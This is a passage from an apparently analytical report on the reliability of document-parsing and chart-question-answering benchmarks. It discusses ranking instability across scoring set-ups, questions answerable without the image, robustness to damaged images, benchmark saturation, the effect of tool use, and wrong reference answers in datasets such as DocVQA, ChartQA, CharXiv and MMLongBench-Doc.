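| Page layout | 0.49 | 0.27 to 0.60 |
| Digital pages or scanned copies of them | 0.80 | one comparison |
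| Text metric | 0.78 | 0.70 to 0.87 |

The choice of reference format had the largest effect, even though both formats come from the same annotations. The Markdown version merges, omits or rewrites some blocks, while scoring against the JSON leaves eleven categories out of the text score. The disagreement arises mainly in block-level matching, where a correct paragraph can score close to zero if the program pairs it with the wrong block. The differences in content cannot explain most of it, because the two formats agreed fairly well when the program compared whole pages. Even with adaptive matching on both sides, agreement between the two formats was only 0.40.

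Individual models' ranks could change a lot. With adaptive matching against the JSON reference, GLM-OCR came 2nd and RolmOCR 14th. With one-to-one matching against the Markdown reference, GLM-OCR fell to 13th and RolmOCR rose to 5th. GLM-OCR ranked above RolmOCR in all three JSON set-ups and below it in all three Markdown ones. Afolabi and Lee suggest that GLM-OCR adds more formatting marks, which lower its score only slightly under JSON scoring, while RolmOCR divides its text differently from the annotators. They do not claim that either ranking is correct.

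JSON scoring may also be too forgiving of added text. In about a quarter of the 20,610 combinations of page and model, the output scored well against the JSON reference but lower against the Markdown one. The reverse happened in fewer than 1%. After looking at several hundred examples, the researchers linked many of the lower Markdown scores to duplicated or invented text and to extra formatting. They have not tested this explanation on a separately labelled sample. If it is right, a parser that invents a sentence may lose few points under OmniDocBench's default scoring, which would be a serious problem for anyone using the output as a record.

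Differences between page types mattered nearly as much. Model rankings on academic papers were almost unrelated to those on research reports (tau = 0.07). dots.ocr, a specialised model, came first overall but tenth on academic papers, and Dolphin 1.5 came 11th overall but fourth on three-column pages. Some of this variation is probably chance, since each group contains only part of the benchmark and there are just 52 three-column pages. Even so, a publisher converting academic papers would do better to use the scores for that page type than the overall ranking.

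Changing the metric had less effect, but it did change which model ranked first. dots.ocr led on edit distance, while Youtu-Parsing ranked fourth there but first on both BLEU and METEOR.

### How far the RankShift results reach

Sixteen models are too few to estimate tau precisely. With adaptive matching, tau between the two reference formats is 0.40, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.77. For whole pages, tau is 0.77, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.95. The intervals overlap, so a different selection of models might show a much smaller difference.

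The evidence is stronger for these particular 16 models. Afolabi and Lee also resampled the pages while keeping the models fixed. With adaptive matching, 25.8% of model pairs changed order (interval 20.8% to 29.2%), compared with 10.0% with whole pages (interval 5.8% to 15.8%). The difference is therefore unlikely to come from a few unusual pages. Their significance tests are less convincing because they treat the 120 pairs as independent, although each model appears in 15 of them. Some published reversal rates are also slightly lower than they should be given the corresponding values of tau.

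All the main rankings use text edit distance alone. Afolabi and Lee left out tables and formulas because the program extracts these before the text matching they wanted to study. Tables and formulas make up two-thirds of OmniDocBench's official score, so a ranking by overall score could be more or less stable than the text rankings. Afolabi and Lee also studied only one benchmark and did not ask people which transcriptions were better, so their results cannot show which of the six set-ups comes closest to a careful reader's judgment.

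## Whether a correct answer shows the skill the benchmark names

Even when a benchmark scores an answer fairly, the score doesn't show how the model reached it. A model can answer a chart question correctly by guessing, copying a number beside a bar, or following a pattern from thousands of similar training questions. It then earns the same credit as a model that worked the answer out from the chart.

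### Guessing without the image

An item is blind-solvable if a model answers it correctly without seeing the image. *CHAOS* (Moured, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from ChartQA. One question asks for the missing number in the sequence 24, __, 32, 33, 42. Most models that saw only a black image guessed between 28 and 30. The reference answer is 29, so ChartQA's 5% tolerance accepts all these guesses. The other question asks for the major cause of death in the United States, and models can answer "heart disease" from general knowledge.

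The most direct way to test whether a correct answer depends on reading the chart is to give a model the same questions with and without the charts. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make reasonable guesses at CharXiv's questions without seeing the charts, and Moured and colleagues gave four models black images in place of ChartQA's charts. The table includes two of those four models.

| Questions | Model | Without the chart | With the chart |
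|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv, reasoning | GPT-4o | 10.8% | 47.1% |
| CharXiv, descriptive | GPT-4o | 19.9% | 84.5% |
| ChartQA, human-written | Qwen2.5-VL | 14.9% | 80.7% |
| ChartQA, machine-written | Qwen2.5-VL | 9.3% | 95.0% |
| ChartQA, human-written | ChartMoE | 17.5% | 78.1% |
| ChartQA, machine-written | ChartMoE | 13.8% | 91.0% |

Blind scores also depend on whether a model will guess. In *Unraveling the Truth*, Mukhopadhyay, Qidwai and colleagues (2024) asked models 400 ChartQA questions with blank charts. GPT-4o got 6 right and Gemini 1.5 Flash none, while Qwen-VL, a small open model, got 54. The two commercial models probably declined to answer more often, since GPT-4o did much better on CharXiv when the prompt asked it to guess.

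### One lucky model among 27

*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* reports a much larger figure from building DatBench, the DatologyAI Team's filtered collection of benchmarks. The team gave 27 models, most with 1 to 10 billion parameters, only the text of each question, and removed any chart or document item that at least one model answered correctly. This removed 47.95% of the chart items and 40.39% of the document items.

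The team published removal rates for each group of benchmarks but only histograms for individual ones. About 85% of the document group comes from OCR-VQA, a set of questions about book covers, and less than 5% from DocVQA, so the 40% figure is weak evidence about DocVQA. The chart group is more balanced, with 5,000 questions from CharXiv, 2,801 from InfographicVQA, 2,500 from ChartQA and 1,948 from ChartQAPro. In an appendix, the team describes blind solvability on ChartQA and its variants as "near-zero", which is hard to reconcile with the black-image results, in which Qwen2.5-VL alone answered about 12% of ChartQA correctly. The DatBench tests included the same model family.

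The removal rule is very strict, because one correct guess by any of the 27 models removes an item. If each model has a 5% chance of guessing the answer independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%. With a 1% chance each, it is 24%. The real probabilities are lower, because models from the same family tend to make similar guesses. The DatologyAI Team use the same kind of calculation to criticise multiple-choice tests, and for those tests they allowed for guessing by requiring more models to succeed before removing an item. They did not do this for CharXiv because they treated its answers as open-ended.

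Many of CharXiv's descriptive questions are easy to guess, however, especially the quarter whose correct answer is "Not Applicable". A model without the image might well give that answer, particularly if the instructions offer it. If at least one of the 27 models did so on each of these questions, the rule would remove all 1,000 of them, about 17% of all the chart items removed. Yet these questions help test whether a model looks at the chart, because a model that always answered "Not Applicable" would score only about 25% on the descriptive questions.

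Scores also changed much less than one would expect from the share of items removed. After the team removed the blind-solvable chart items and a smaller number with faulty answers, Qwen3-VL 4B's chart score fell from 66.7% to 63.5% and InternVL2 2B's from 38.3% to 32.5%, while Qwen2.5-VL 7B's rose from 63.3% to 63.8%. Removing the faulty items, which every model had failed, should have raised these scores by one to three points, so the blind-solvable items had added roughly two to seven points. That matters when comparing two close models, but most of these models' chart scores did not come from blind-solvable items.

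### Reading the labels instead of the chart

A model can also need the image but use little more than its words and numbers, as when Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 74.1% of ChartQA from written notes on the charts. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) gives a similar figure for long documents. This benchmark is a corrected version of an earlier test and has 1,071 questions about 134 PDF files. Many PDFs contain a text layer, which is stored text that software can extract without processing the page image.

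According to the benchmark's labels, 231 of the about 470 questions marked as relying on a chart or figure (a total implied by the published counts) need only the text layer, usually because the chart prints the required number as text. Another 75 questions without the mark need the page image, such as one asking how many bar charts a report contains. A language model produced the labels in a single pass at a low effort setting, and nobody checked them, so the true share could be quite different. Still, a test of visual ability based on the chart and figure marks would probably include many questions that a text-only system could answer.

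Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested more directly how much printed values matter. They used the data behind ChartQA's test charts to redraw them in dozens of styles with Matplotlib, a plotting library, and people checked that the questions remained answerable. The table shows accuracy on 100 simple questions about charts with more than one data series. The researchers kept ChartQA's 5% tolerance but required years to match exactly.

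| Version of the chart | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o | InternLM-XComposer2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 89% | 77% | 62% |
| Redrawn, values printed at the points | 86% | 90% | 59% | 34% |
| Redrawn, no printed values | 67% | 43% | 51% | 17% |
| Redrawn as horizontal stacked bars | 30% | 20% | 22% | 16% |
| Redrawn with a logarithmic scale | 38% | 41% | 5% | 11% |

GPT-4o scored about the same on the original charts and on redrawn charts with printed values, but less than half as much on redrawn charts without them. Its high ChartQA score therefore depended largely on reading labels and was poor evidence that it could estimate a value from an axis. Qwen-VL scored 28 points lower on the redrawn charts even when the values were printed, so the change of style alone lowered its score.

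People's scores would drop in some of these cases too. Reading an unlabelled bar to within 5% is difficult, and a stacked bar requires the reader to subtract one estimate from another. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the table is better evidence of what ChartQA measured than of what current models can do.

### New questions about the same charts

Wang and colleagues ran a stress test on 174 items from older benchmarks, changing the questions and the charts separately. In one version, they kept the charts but wrote new questions that departed from the old templates. In the other, they kept the question types but used charts from scientific papers that looked about equally complex. They balanced the yes and no answers so that a model couldn't gain by favouring one.

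The largest drop was on the new questions, where the open model SPHINX V2 fell from 63.2% to 28.7%. Each version had 174 items, so the margin of error on the difference is about ten points, and chance cannot explain the drop. Greater difficulty probably doesn't explain it either, because the commercial models' scores held up. SPHINX V2 had apparently learned to answer certain kinds of question about the older charts without becoming equally good at other kinds.

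### Blurred charts and misspelled questions

In *CHAOS*, Moured and colleagues damaged ChartQA's images or the wording of its questions, leaving the charts' content largely unchanged. They used ten kinds of image damage, including blur, warping, fading and speckles, and five kinds of error in the question, such as missing or swapped letters, each at three levels of severity.

Forty-two volunteers helped set the levels of image damage. At the easy level, at least 90% of them could still read the chart and answer correctly. The hard level was the most severe at which anyone succeeded. The table shows average accuracy for five of the 13 models.

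| Model | Undamaged | Easy image damage | Hard image damage | Easy question errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (general) | 87.8% | 85.5% | 49.9% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o (general) | 72.5% | 69.9% | 45.5% | 66.6% |
| DocOwl2 (documents) | 69.7% | 66.8% | 29.7% | 64.3% |
| ChartMoE (charts) | 84.5% | 78.5% | 38.9% | 78.0% |
| ChartAssistant (charts) | 79.9% | 48.3% | 24.9% | 50.8% |

The easy level of image damage is the most informative, because most people failed at the hard one. At the easy level, ten of the 13 models lost 2 to 10 points, and the other three, all chart specialists, lost 28 to 32. Moured and colleagues write that performance drops by at least 4%, but five models in their results lost less than four points.

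ChartAssistant scored 7 points higher than GPT-4o on clean charts but 22 points lower on slightly damaged ones. The ordinary ChartQA score would therefore have misled a firm choosing between them for photographed reports. ChartAssistant also lost 29 points when the questions contained small errors, so its weaknesses were not limited to reading damaged images.

Some of the points a model loses on CHAOS do not reflect a weakness in the model. One kind of image damage shifts the chart and can push the answer out of view. Some question errors replace words, and a published example turns "values in the More strict" into "valuable in the Widest strict", which a person might not understand either. A model that fails on a blurred chart may also still read clear ones well, so CHAOS is better evidence of how a model performs in real working conditions than of whether its answers on the original charts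 were lucky.

### Training on similar charts and questions

Training on a benchmark's training split is legitimate, unlike training on leaked test answers, but it can still inflate a score. ChartQA's training split contains many charts from the same four websites as the test split, and many questions in the same style. A model trained on it can learn where Statista prints its values and what crowd workers tend to ask. Hiding the test answers doesn't prevent this, because the test questions still have the same style.

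A third possibility is that the model was trained on pages from the source websites. A model trained on a Statista page about youth unemployment in the Gambia may recall the figure even if it never saw the benchmark's question. Tests with blank images can catch some of these cases, but they might miss those where the model needs to see the chart's title to recall the figure.

The evidence that training overlap inflates scores is suggestive but indirect. The seven open models in Wang and colleagues' stress test had all trained on the training splits of DVQA and ChartQA, and most did much worse on the altered items. The researchers hypothesize that the similarity between training and test data explains this gap. They also found that open models' accuracy on CharXiv's descriptive questions fell by 30–50% on charts with six or more subplots, compared with 10–30% for commercial models. They suspect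 this is because DVQA and ChartQA contain no such charts. But the open and commercial models differed in many other ways, including size.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues sorted ChartQA's questions by difficulty and compared simple questions about simple charts in the machine-written and human-written halves of the test. MatCha, a small model built for charts, correctly answered 91.4% of the machine-written questions but only 57.0% of the human-written ones. GPT-4o scored 94.2% and 88.6%, so the human-written questions were probably a little harder, but not by enough to explain MatCha's 34-point gap. The researchers think MatCha had been trained on similar machine-written questions.

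The CHAOS results complicate this explanation, because training on similar data evidently doesn't always make a model fragile. The CHAOS paper describes all five chart specialists as fine-tuned on chart datasets such as ChartQA, yet two of them, ChartMoE and TinyChart, lost only about six points under mild image damage. None of these three studies ran a direct test, which would train two otherwise identical models, one with the training split and one without, and compare them on original and altered questions.

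### Separating text extraction from question answering

A wrong answer is ambiguous too, since the model may have misread the page or misused what it read. Benkirane and colleagues tried to separate these causes in DISCO. They had a system extract all the text from a page, checked whether that text contained the reference answer, and had a language model answer the question from the text alone. The table gives their results on a sample of 500 DocVQA questions. The last column shows the same model's score when it answered directly from the image.

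| System that extracted the text | Text contained the answer | Final answer correct | Direct from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure (commercial OCR) | 87.1% | 87.6% | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 87.0% | 89.6% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 44.8% | 42.5% | 87.7% |

In the two-step systems, the final score closely follows the quality of the extracted text, so most failures probably arose before the language model received the question. Checking whether the extracted text contains the answer is an imperfect test, because a short answer can appear there by accident.

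GPT-5 nano answered 87.7% of the DocVQA questions correctly from the image, but its transcriptions contained the answer less than half the time. A high DocVQA score therefore doesn't show that a model can transcribe the page, and a firm that needs searchable archives should test transcription separately.

A model that can read a document may also score poorly because of how it formats its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's direct answers contained the reference answer 90.4% of the time, but they scored only 0.066 on ANLS, DocVQA's official metric, because the model added explanation around the answers.

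DISCO's more lenient rule has the opposite weakness of favouring long answers. This casts doubt on the OCR pipeline's lead over direct reading on DUDE, the multi-page test. The pipeline scored 56.2% with a prompt that produced answers with an ANLS of zero, which suggests they were long. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, its answers were much closer in form to the references, with an ANLS of 0.50, but only 47.0% contained the reference, compared with 49.8% for direct reading.

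The study's text extraction figures for DUDE are also doubtful. According to them, the answer appeared in Azure's extracted text 74.6% of the time and in Mistral's only 35.7% of the time, yet both pipelines had a final score of 56.2%. The extraction figures are much closer to the final scores on InfographicVQA (75.4% and 36.8%), so they may belong to that benchmark.

On French medical prescriptions, OCR software and vision-language models all had character error rates of about 65%. The vision-language models had often organised the text into labelled fields, such as the product name and dose unit, while the reference was plain text. Benkirane and colleagues conclude that the scoring counted this reformatting as misreading, which made the models look worse at reading than they were.

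## How close the leading scores are to the maximum

The best published scores on DocVQA and OmniDocBench are now about 97 out of 100. People often call such benchmarks saturated, but they use the word to mean that scores are near 100, that scores are bunched together, or that scores are above the human baseline. One of these can be true of a benchmark without the others.

### Score histories

The table shows how leading scores have risen on four benchmarks. DocVQA's figures are ANLS multiplied by 100, and CharXiv's are for models without extra tools. The ChartQA score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from Anthropic and is slightly higher than the 90.5 given in *ChartQAPro*.

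| Benchmark | At launch | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 66.5 (BERT, 2020) | 96.5 (Qwen2-VL-72B, 2024), 97.1 (Qwen3-VL-235B, 2025) |
| ChartQA | 45.5 (VisionTaPas, 2022) | 90.8 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024) |
| CharXiv, reasoning | 47.1 (GPT-4o, 2024) | 60.2 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024), 88.9 (Claude Mythos 5, 2026) |
| OmniDocBench | Different formula | 90.9 (MinerU 2.5, 2025), 96.6 (OvisOCR2, 2026) |

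DocVQA's best score has risen by only 0.6 points since 2024. The recent figures come from LLM Stats' *DocVQAtest* list, which covers the test split and is separate from the site's other DocVQA list. The top score on *DocVQAtest* was still 97.1 in June 2026. All 11 models listed are from Alibaba's Qwen family, and Alibaba reported all the scores itself, so the list doesn't show how the newest models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic compare.

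OmniDocBench scores are harder to compare over time because the test changed, so the 5.7-point difference between 90.9 and 96.6 does not measure progress. The 90.9 is for version 1.5. The 96.6, from Alibaba's *OvisOCR2 Technical Report*, is for version 1.6, which has harder pages and more lenient text matching.

OCRBench v2 started much lower, with GPT-4o averaging 46.5 on the public English questions. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so its score is a poor guide to how far current models are from the maximum. On CC-OCR v2, a newer test with a similar mix of tasks, the best average in 2026 was 76.6.

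### Three meanings of saturation

The next table applies the three meanings to these benchmarks. A dash means that the benchmark has no widely used human score.

| Benchmark | Near 100? | Bunched together? | Above the human score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | Yes, 97.1 | Yes, top five within 1.0 point | No, people scored 98.1 |
| ChartQA | Not quite, about 90 | Yes, many models at 85–90 | – |
| CharXiv, reasoning (no tools) | Not quite, 88.9 | No, two recent Claude models 8.4 points apart | Yes, people scored 80.5 |
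| OmniDocBench | Yes, 96.6 | Yes, top three within 1.1 points on version 1.5 | – |
| OCRBench v2 | No, 46.5 at launch | Top two 1.3 points apart at launch | – |

DocVQA is almost the opposite of CharXiv. Its leading scores are high and close together but remain below the human score on the same measure. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scores 96.1, one point below a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family. A buyer who looked only at this benchmark would see little reason to pay for the larger model.

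Scores on a benchmark can keep rising after models reach the human baseline. On CharXiv's reasoning questions, without tools, Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human score of 80.5% and Claude Mythos 5 then scored 88.9%, so the benchmark was still separating models well above the human level. A human score depends on the participants' attention, their time and how they phrased their answers, none of which limits a model. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* leaves human baselines out of its definition of saturation for similar reasons, and adds that they are often missing or inconsistently measured.

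Even a model that reads perfectly may be unable to score 100%, because some reference answers are wrong and scoring rules reject some correct answers. In the audit by Ye and colleagues, the judge found that seven of GPT-5.4's 200 DocVQA answers had lost credit only for their wording. A model that fixed the real mistakes but kept GPT-5.4's phrasing would still have scored only 96.5%, because the other 3.5 points required wording closer to the annotators'.

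The remaining distance to 100 is hard to interpret. The best model on DocVQA is 2.9 points short, probably because of a mix of misread documents, correct answers phrased differently from the reference, and faulty reference answers. The score alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (February 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and the best score is close to the highest that seems achievable. If only the first condition holds, the study calls the benchmark stagnated, since a new kind of model might still score higher.

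The study turns the first condition into an index between 0 and 1. It takes the best score, s₁, the fifth-best score, s₅, and the number of test questions, n:

1. The uncertainty of the gap is SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n].
2. The relative gap is R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE.
3. The index is e^(−R²), so a small gap gives a value near 1.

An index of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation and one of at least 0.9 as very high. The study did not include DocVQA, but the Qwen scores can illustrate the calculation. With s₁ = 0.971, s₅ = 0.961 and n = 5,188, SE is about 0.030 and R about 0.33, which gives an index of 0.896, just below the "very high" band.

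That result depends heavily on how the study calculates standard error. The usual formula divides by n, but the study divides by √n so that the size of the test doesn't dominate the index. DocVQA's 5,188 questions therefore count as only 72, and the five scores look almost completely saturated. Dividing by the full 5,188 would give a standard error of about 0.0036 and an index of about 0.0004, which is in the lowest band, so the same scores would not look saturated at all.

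The index also doesn't test the second condition. It uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so five models bunched at 30% could get the same "very high" rating as five models at 97%, as the study acknowledges. A high value is best read as a sign of bunching, and readers have to judge separately whether any room remains above the leaders.

### Which design choices delay saturation

The researchers found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports by major AI developers. They kept those with clear scoring, public documentation and usable leaderboards, and generally required each to appear in at least five reports. They then added others to fill gaps. Of the final 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high.

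Age and test size had the most consistent links with saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, although this trend alone was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index includes the number of questions, so adding questions lowers its value even if the scores stay the same.

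Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Several other features made no reliable difference:

- **Hidden test answers.** The eight private benchmarks were about as saturated as the 52 public ones. Eight is a small group, so a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed.
- **Open-ended answers.** Tests that let a model write its own answer were no less saturated than multiple-choice tests.
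- **More languages.** Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated, but they were also 16 months younger on average.
- **Varied wording.** Avoiding question templates did not clearly help.

Benchmarks with documented quality problems were more saturated than the rest, but they were also older, averaging 51.5 months compared with 30.9. The study therefore doesn't show whether faulty items speed up saturation or older tests have simply had more scrutiny.

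It is uncertain how far the study's findings apply to document and chart tests, because it set out to cover only text benchmarks, although its list includes VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people. DocVQA fits the general pattern. It is more than six years old, paid workers wrote its questions, and its leading scores are close together even though its test answers are hidden.

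### Cropping, zooming and code

A model's score also depends on whether it can use tools to enlarge part of the chart or write a program to measure it. Without them, a vision-language model has to answer from the image as it first receives it, and small labels may be hard to read.

Suppose the tick for 40 thousand passengers is at pixel row 300 in an image of the tram chart, and the tick for 60 thousand is at row 200. If a program finds the red line's March point at row 295, the value is 40 + 20 × 5/100, or 41 thousand. The model no longer has to judge the height by eye, but it must write a correct program and find the right line.

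The table shows the effect on CharXiv's reasoning questions and on Chartography, a 2026 test from the data company Surge AI. The CharXiv figures come from secondary summaries of Anthropic's results.

| Benchmark | Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.5% | 89.9% | 9.4 |
| CharXiv | Claude Mythos Preview | 86.1% | 93.2% | 7.1 |
| CharXiv | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.9% | 93.5% | 4.6 |
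| Chartography | Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.0% | 75.0% | 58.0 |
| Chartography | Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | 53.4 |
| Chartography | Claude Mythos 5 | 36.0% | 85.2% | 49.2 |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | 43.6 |

The name "CharXiv reasoning" therefore covers two tests, one with tools and one without. Opus 4.8 with tools scores higher than Mythos 5 without them, so a comparison that mixes the two conditions can rank the weaker model first. Mythos 5 leads Mythos Preview by 2.8 points without tools but by only 0.3 with them, so CharXiv looks much more saturated when models use tools.

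The tools behind "with tools" scores have also changed. According to *Section 6*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, the company added Python image-processing tools to the cropping tool it had offered before. It also replaced the model that graded answers, because the old one had made formatting errors. Anthropic re-ran its earlier models under the new conditions, so scores within that report can be compared fairly with each other, but not with older published scores.

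Tools raise scores far more on Chartography than on CharXiv, probably because Chartography's questions call for fine estimates and tools let the model measure the chart. Its 100 tasks use specialised charts, such as wind roses and contour maps, and experts set a range of acceptable answers for each. CharXiv mostly avoids fine estimates, so much of its gain may come from enlarging crowded figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also reports that giving the model tools often raised scores at lower cost than letting it reason for longer.

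Tools don't help on every test. On GDP.pdf, the test on business documents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the following shares of grading criteria met:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 82.7% | 87.1% |

The order of the three models is reversed. The differences are small, and chance may explain some of them, but if a developer published only one column, its choice of column would determine which model looked best.

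Newer models are also closing the gap on Chartography without tools. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page reported a score of 73.4% for the new model, about double Mythos 5's score from the summer. The next two scores in the same comparison were 72.5% and 71.0%. The top three are within 2.4 points of each other on a 100-task test, but more than a quarter of the marks remain to be gained, so this looks more like stagnation than saturation.

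Developers have their own thresholds for dropping a test. In June 2026, after Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, Anthropic called the test saturated and said it planned to stop reporting scores on it. Mythos 5 scored almost the same on CharXiv with tools. A month later, the image section of the Opus 5 report included Chartography and GDP.pdf but not CharXiv.

### High scores on clean pages, low scores on photographs

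A parser can score about 95 on OmniDocBench and still do badly on the documents a business handles. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on financial and insurance documents in *FinixDoc*. They work at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and built the FinixDoc system that comes first in their results.

The benchmark has about 5,000 pages. FinixDigital has 500 clean digital pages from financial reports and insurance clauses, FinixPhoto has 300 phone photographs of medical receipts, and FinixInner has 4,000 photographed pages from internal work, such as identity documents and expense statements. Another 200 pages are extremely large.

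The published overall scores are not directly comparable, because OmniDocBench averages scores for text, tables and formulas, while the Ant Group benchmark averages scores for text, tables and reading order. The OmniDocBench column below applies the Ant Group calculation to each model's published results on version 1.5, so that all four columns measure the same things.

| Model | OmniDocBench | FinixDigital | FinixPhoto | FinixInner |
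|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youtu-Parsing | 95.4 | 89.3 | 60.9 | 78.7 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 95.0 | 85.4 | 41.3 | 61.1 |
| GLM-OCR | 94.9 | 86.3 | 45.8 | 70.3 |
| FinixDoc-VL | 93.3 | 93.2 | 67.0 | 84.1 |
| MinerU 2.5 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 (general-purpose) | 90.9 | 85.1 | 65.6 | 76.9 |

GLM-OCR scores 49 points lower on the photographed receipts than on OmniDocBench. Its text edit distance rises from 0.045 to 0.521, so it gets roughly half the text on the receipts wrong. Kimi-K2.5 ranks last of the six models on OmniDocBench but second on the receipts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that specialised parsers are more sensitive to blur, glare and creases because they are smaller and were trained on less varied data.

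The drop on clean financial pages is less convincing as evidence for the researchers' claim that financial documents make special demands, because MinerU 2.5 loses only 0.2 points there. The researchers also designed their annotation rules to be compatible with MinerU 2.5, so other parsers may have lost points for following different conventions. Different conventions can't explain the drop on photographs, where MinerU 2.5 itself falls to 43.1.

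FinixDoc-VL's lead also needs caution, because the team's software drafted the reference answers from that model's output before people checked and corrected them. Any mistakes or stylistic habits that the reviewers missed would favour FinixDoc-VL. Most of the pages are also internal, and the team released only a subset, so outsiders can't check the full results. But the main finding doesn't depend on which model came first, since even FinixDoc-VL scored only 67.0 on the receipts.

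On the extremely large pages, the systems sometimes failed to return any usable result. GLM-OCR succeeded on 34% of them, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-235B on 68%, and the full FinixDoc system, which cuts a page into pieces and joins the results, on 92%. The other two models had to process each page whole, so the gap reflects the value of splitting pages more than a difference in reading ability.

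Results for OvisOCR2 support the same conclusion and don't depend on Ant Group's references. The model scored 96.58 on OmniDocBench and 75.06 on PureDocBench, another test of document parsing. Both were the highest scores reported at the time, but the first was within four points of the maximum and the second was 25 points below it.

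## Wrong and ambiguous reference answers: kinds, causes and measured rates

Several teams have checked document and chart datasets for faulty items and reported rates from 0.04% to 33%. Much of the spread comes from how each team chose the items it checked.

### What can be wrong with an item

Researchers at Stanford AI Lab sort flawed benchmark questions by whether the question is ambiguous, the answer key is wrong or the automatic grading is faulty. Document and chart tests also contain questions that nobody could answer from the image.

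Many of the clearest examples come from MMLongBench-Doc, a 2024 test with 1,082 questions about 135 PDF files that average 47.5 pages each. Zhang published a corrected version, MMLongBench-Doc-V2, in August 2026 with a note on nearly every change. One question asks for the percentage change in Amazon's return allowance from 2016 to 2017. The allowance fell from 156 to 62, so the answer is −60.3%, but the reference answer was 60.3%. Another question had a reference answer of 17 for the number of entries in a troubleshooting table that has 15, because the annotator had counted wrapped lines as separate entries. Zhang thinks the hardest errors to spot are values copied from a neighbouring row, because the wrong number looks plausible.

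Other questions have more than one defensible answer. One asks for a company's "total debt", but the filing lists short-term borrowings, current maturities, long-term debt and lease liabilities separately, and the annotator did not specify which to include. Zhang first reworded the question to cover "all debt plus all lease liabilities", but this created a new ambiguity because $41 million of short-term borrowings appeared only in a note. The final wording names the balance sheet lines to include. A reference answer can also be incomplete, listing only some of the items that belong in it.

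Some questions have no answer in the document. One asks for the packaging company Amcor's interest coverage ratio in 2020, but the document is an annual report from the retailer Best Buy, and the reference answer is Best Buy's ratio for 2023. *ChartREG++* (2026) found a similar fault in a set derived from ChartQA, where a question asks about Welsh GDP growth but the chart doesn't show Welsh GDP. Ten MMLongBench-Doc questions are unanswerable because the benchmark's makers released the wrong PDF under the right filename. In other cases the image contains the answer, but the resolution is too low to read it.

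On an ambiguous question, a model's score depends on which interpretation it uses. When the document does not contain the answer, a model scores zero for pointing this out but might match the reference by guessing.

### Where the faults come from

Copying text seems to produce fewer errors than describing or interpreting it. *ChartGalaxy++* (2026), a dataset of labelled charts, measured the errors in its test annotations before people corrected them. Transcription errors appeared in 134 of 34,242 pieces of text (0.39%), and 27 of the 21,856 pieces that contained digits had a wrong number. Errors appeared in 3,053 of 99,010 descriptions (3.1%) of what a chart element was or did. If other datasets follow the same pattern, DocVQA, whose answers are nearly all copied text, should have fewer wrong references than benchmarks that require counting or calculation.

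Automatic generation can introduce errors that a human annotator would be unlikely to make. *DocAttriBench* (2026) includes a hand check of 100 examples from Paper-VISA, a set of generated questions with boxes marking where the answers appear. A third of the examples had at least one error. In 10%, the answer was wrong, incomplete or not on the page, and in 23% the box was in the wrong place. Another 4% asked about a red box that the dataset's makers drew on the page while generating the questions, but which is absent from the pages used for testing. With 100 examples, the 95% interval for the overall error rate is about 25% to 43%. A wrong box doesn't affect scores in a test that grades only the answer.

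Software can also attach a correct answer to the wrong place. *BoundingDocs* records the position of each answer, and in about 20% of cases the answer's text appeared more than once on the page. In a small sample of questions with several marked positions, the researchers found that about 38% had at least one position unrelated to the question. On an invoice, for example, the "2" that gives the hours worked may also appear in the date.

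*PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) reported faults in eight figures from ChartX, a set of software-drawn charts with their data tables. Some data tables had columns that the chart didn't show, some drawing scripts contained typos or undefined variables, and some stacked bars were labelled with totals where the data gave the individual segments. Carstensen looked for figures where several models disagreed with the reference and checked each one by eye. All eight were in the part of ChartX used for development. Carstensen didn't audit the charts behind the published scores, so the eight cases give no error rate for ChartX.

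The people running a test can also introduce errors into sound data. Carstensen's first version compared models on 529 charts from PlotQA, another set of software-drawn charts. On 427 of these, the scoring program read the wrong field and used the category labels, which were years, instead of the bar lengths, so a model could score well by copying the years printed on the chart. After the correction, the score of GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, fell from 86.3% to 56.7%. Carstensen withdrew the claim that every general-purpose model tested had beaten DePlot, a specialised chart reader, on both benchmarks.

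### Items that 27 models all failed

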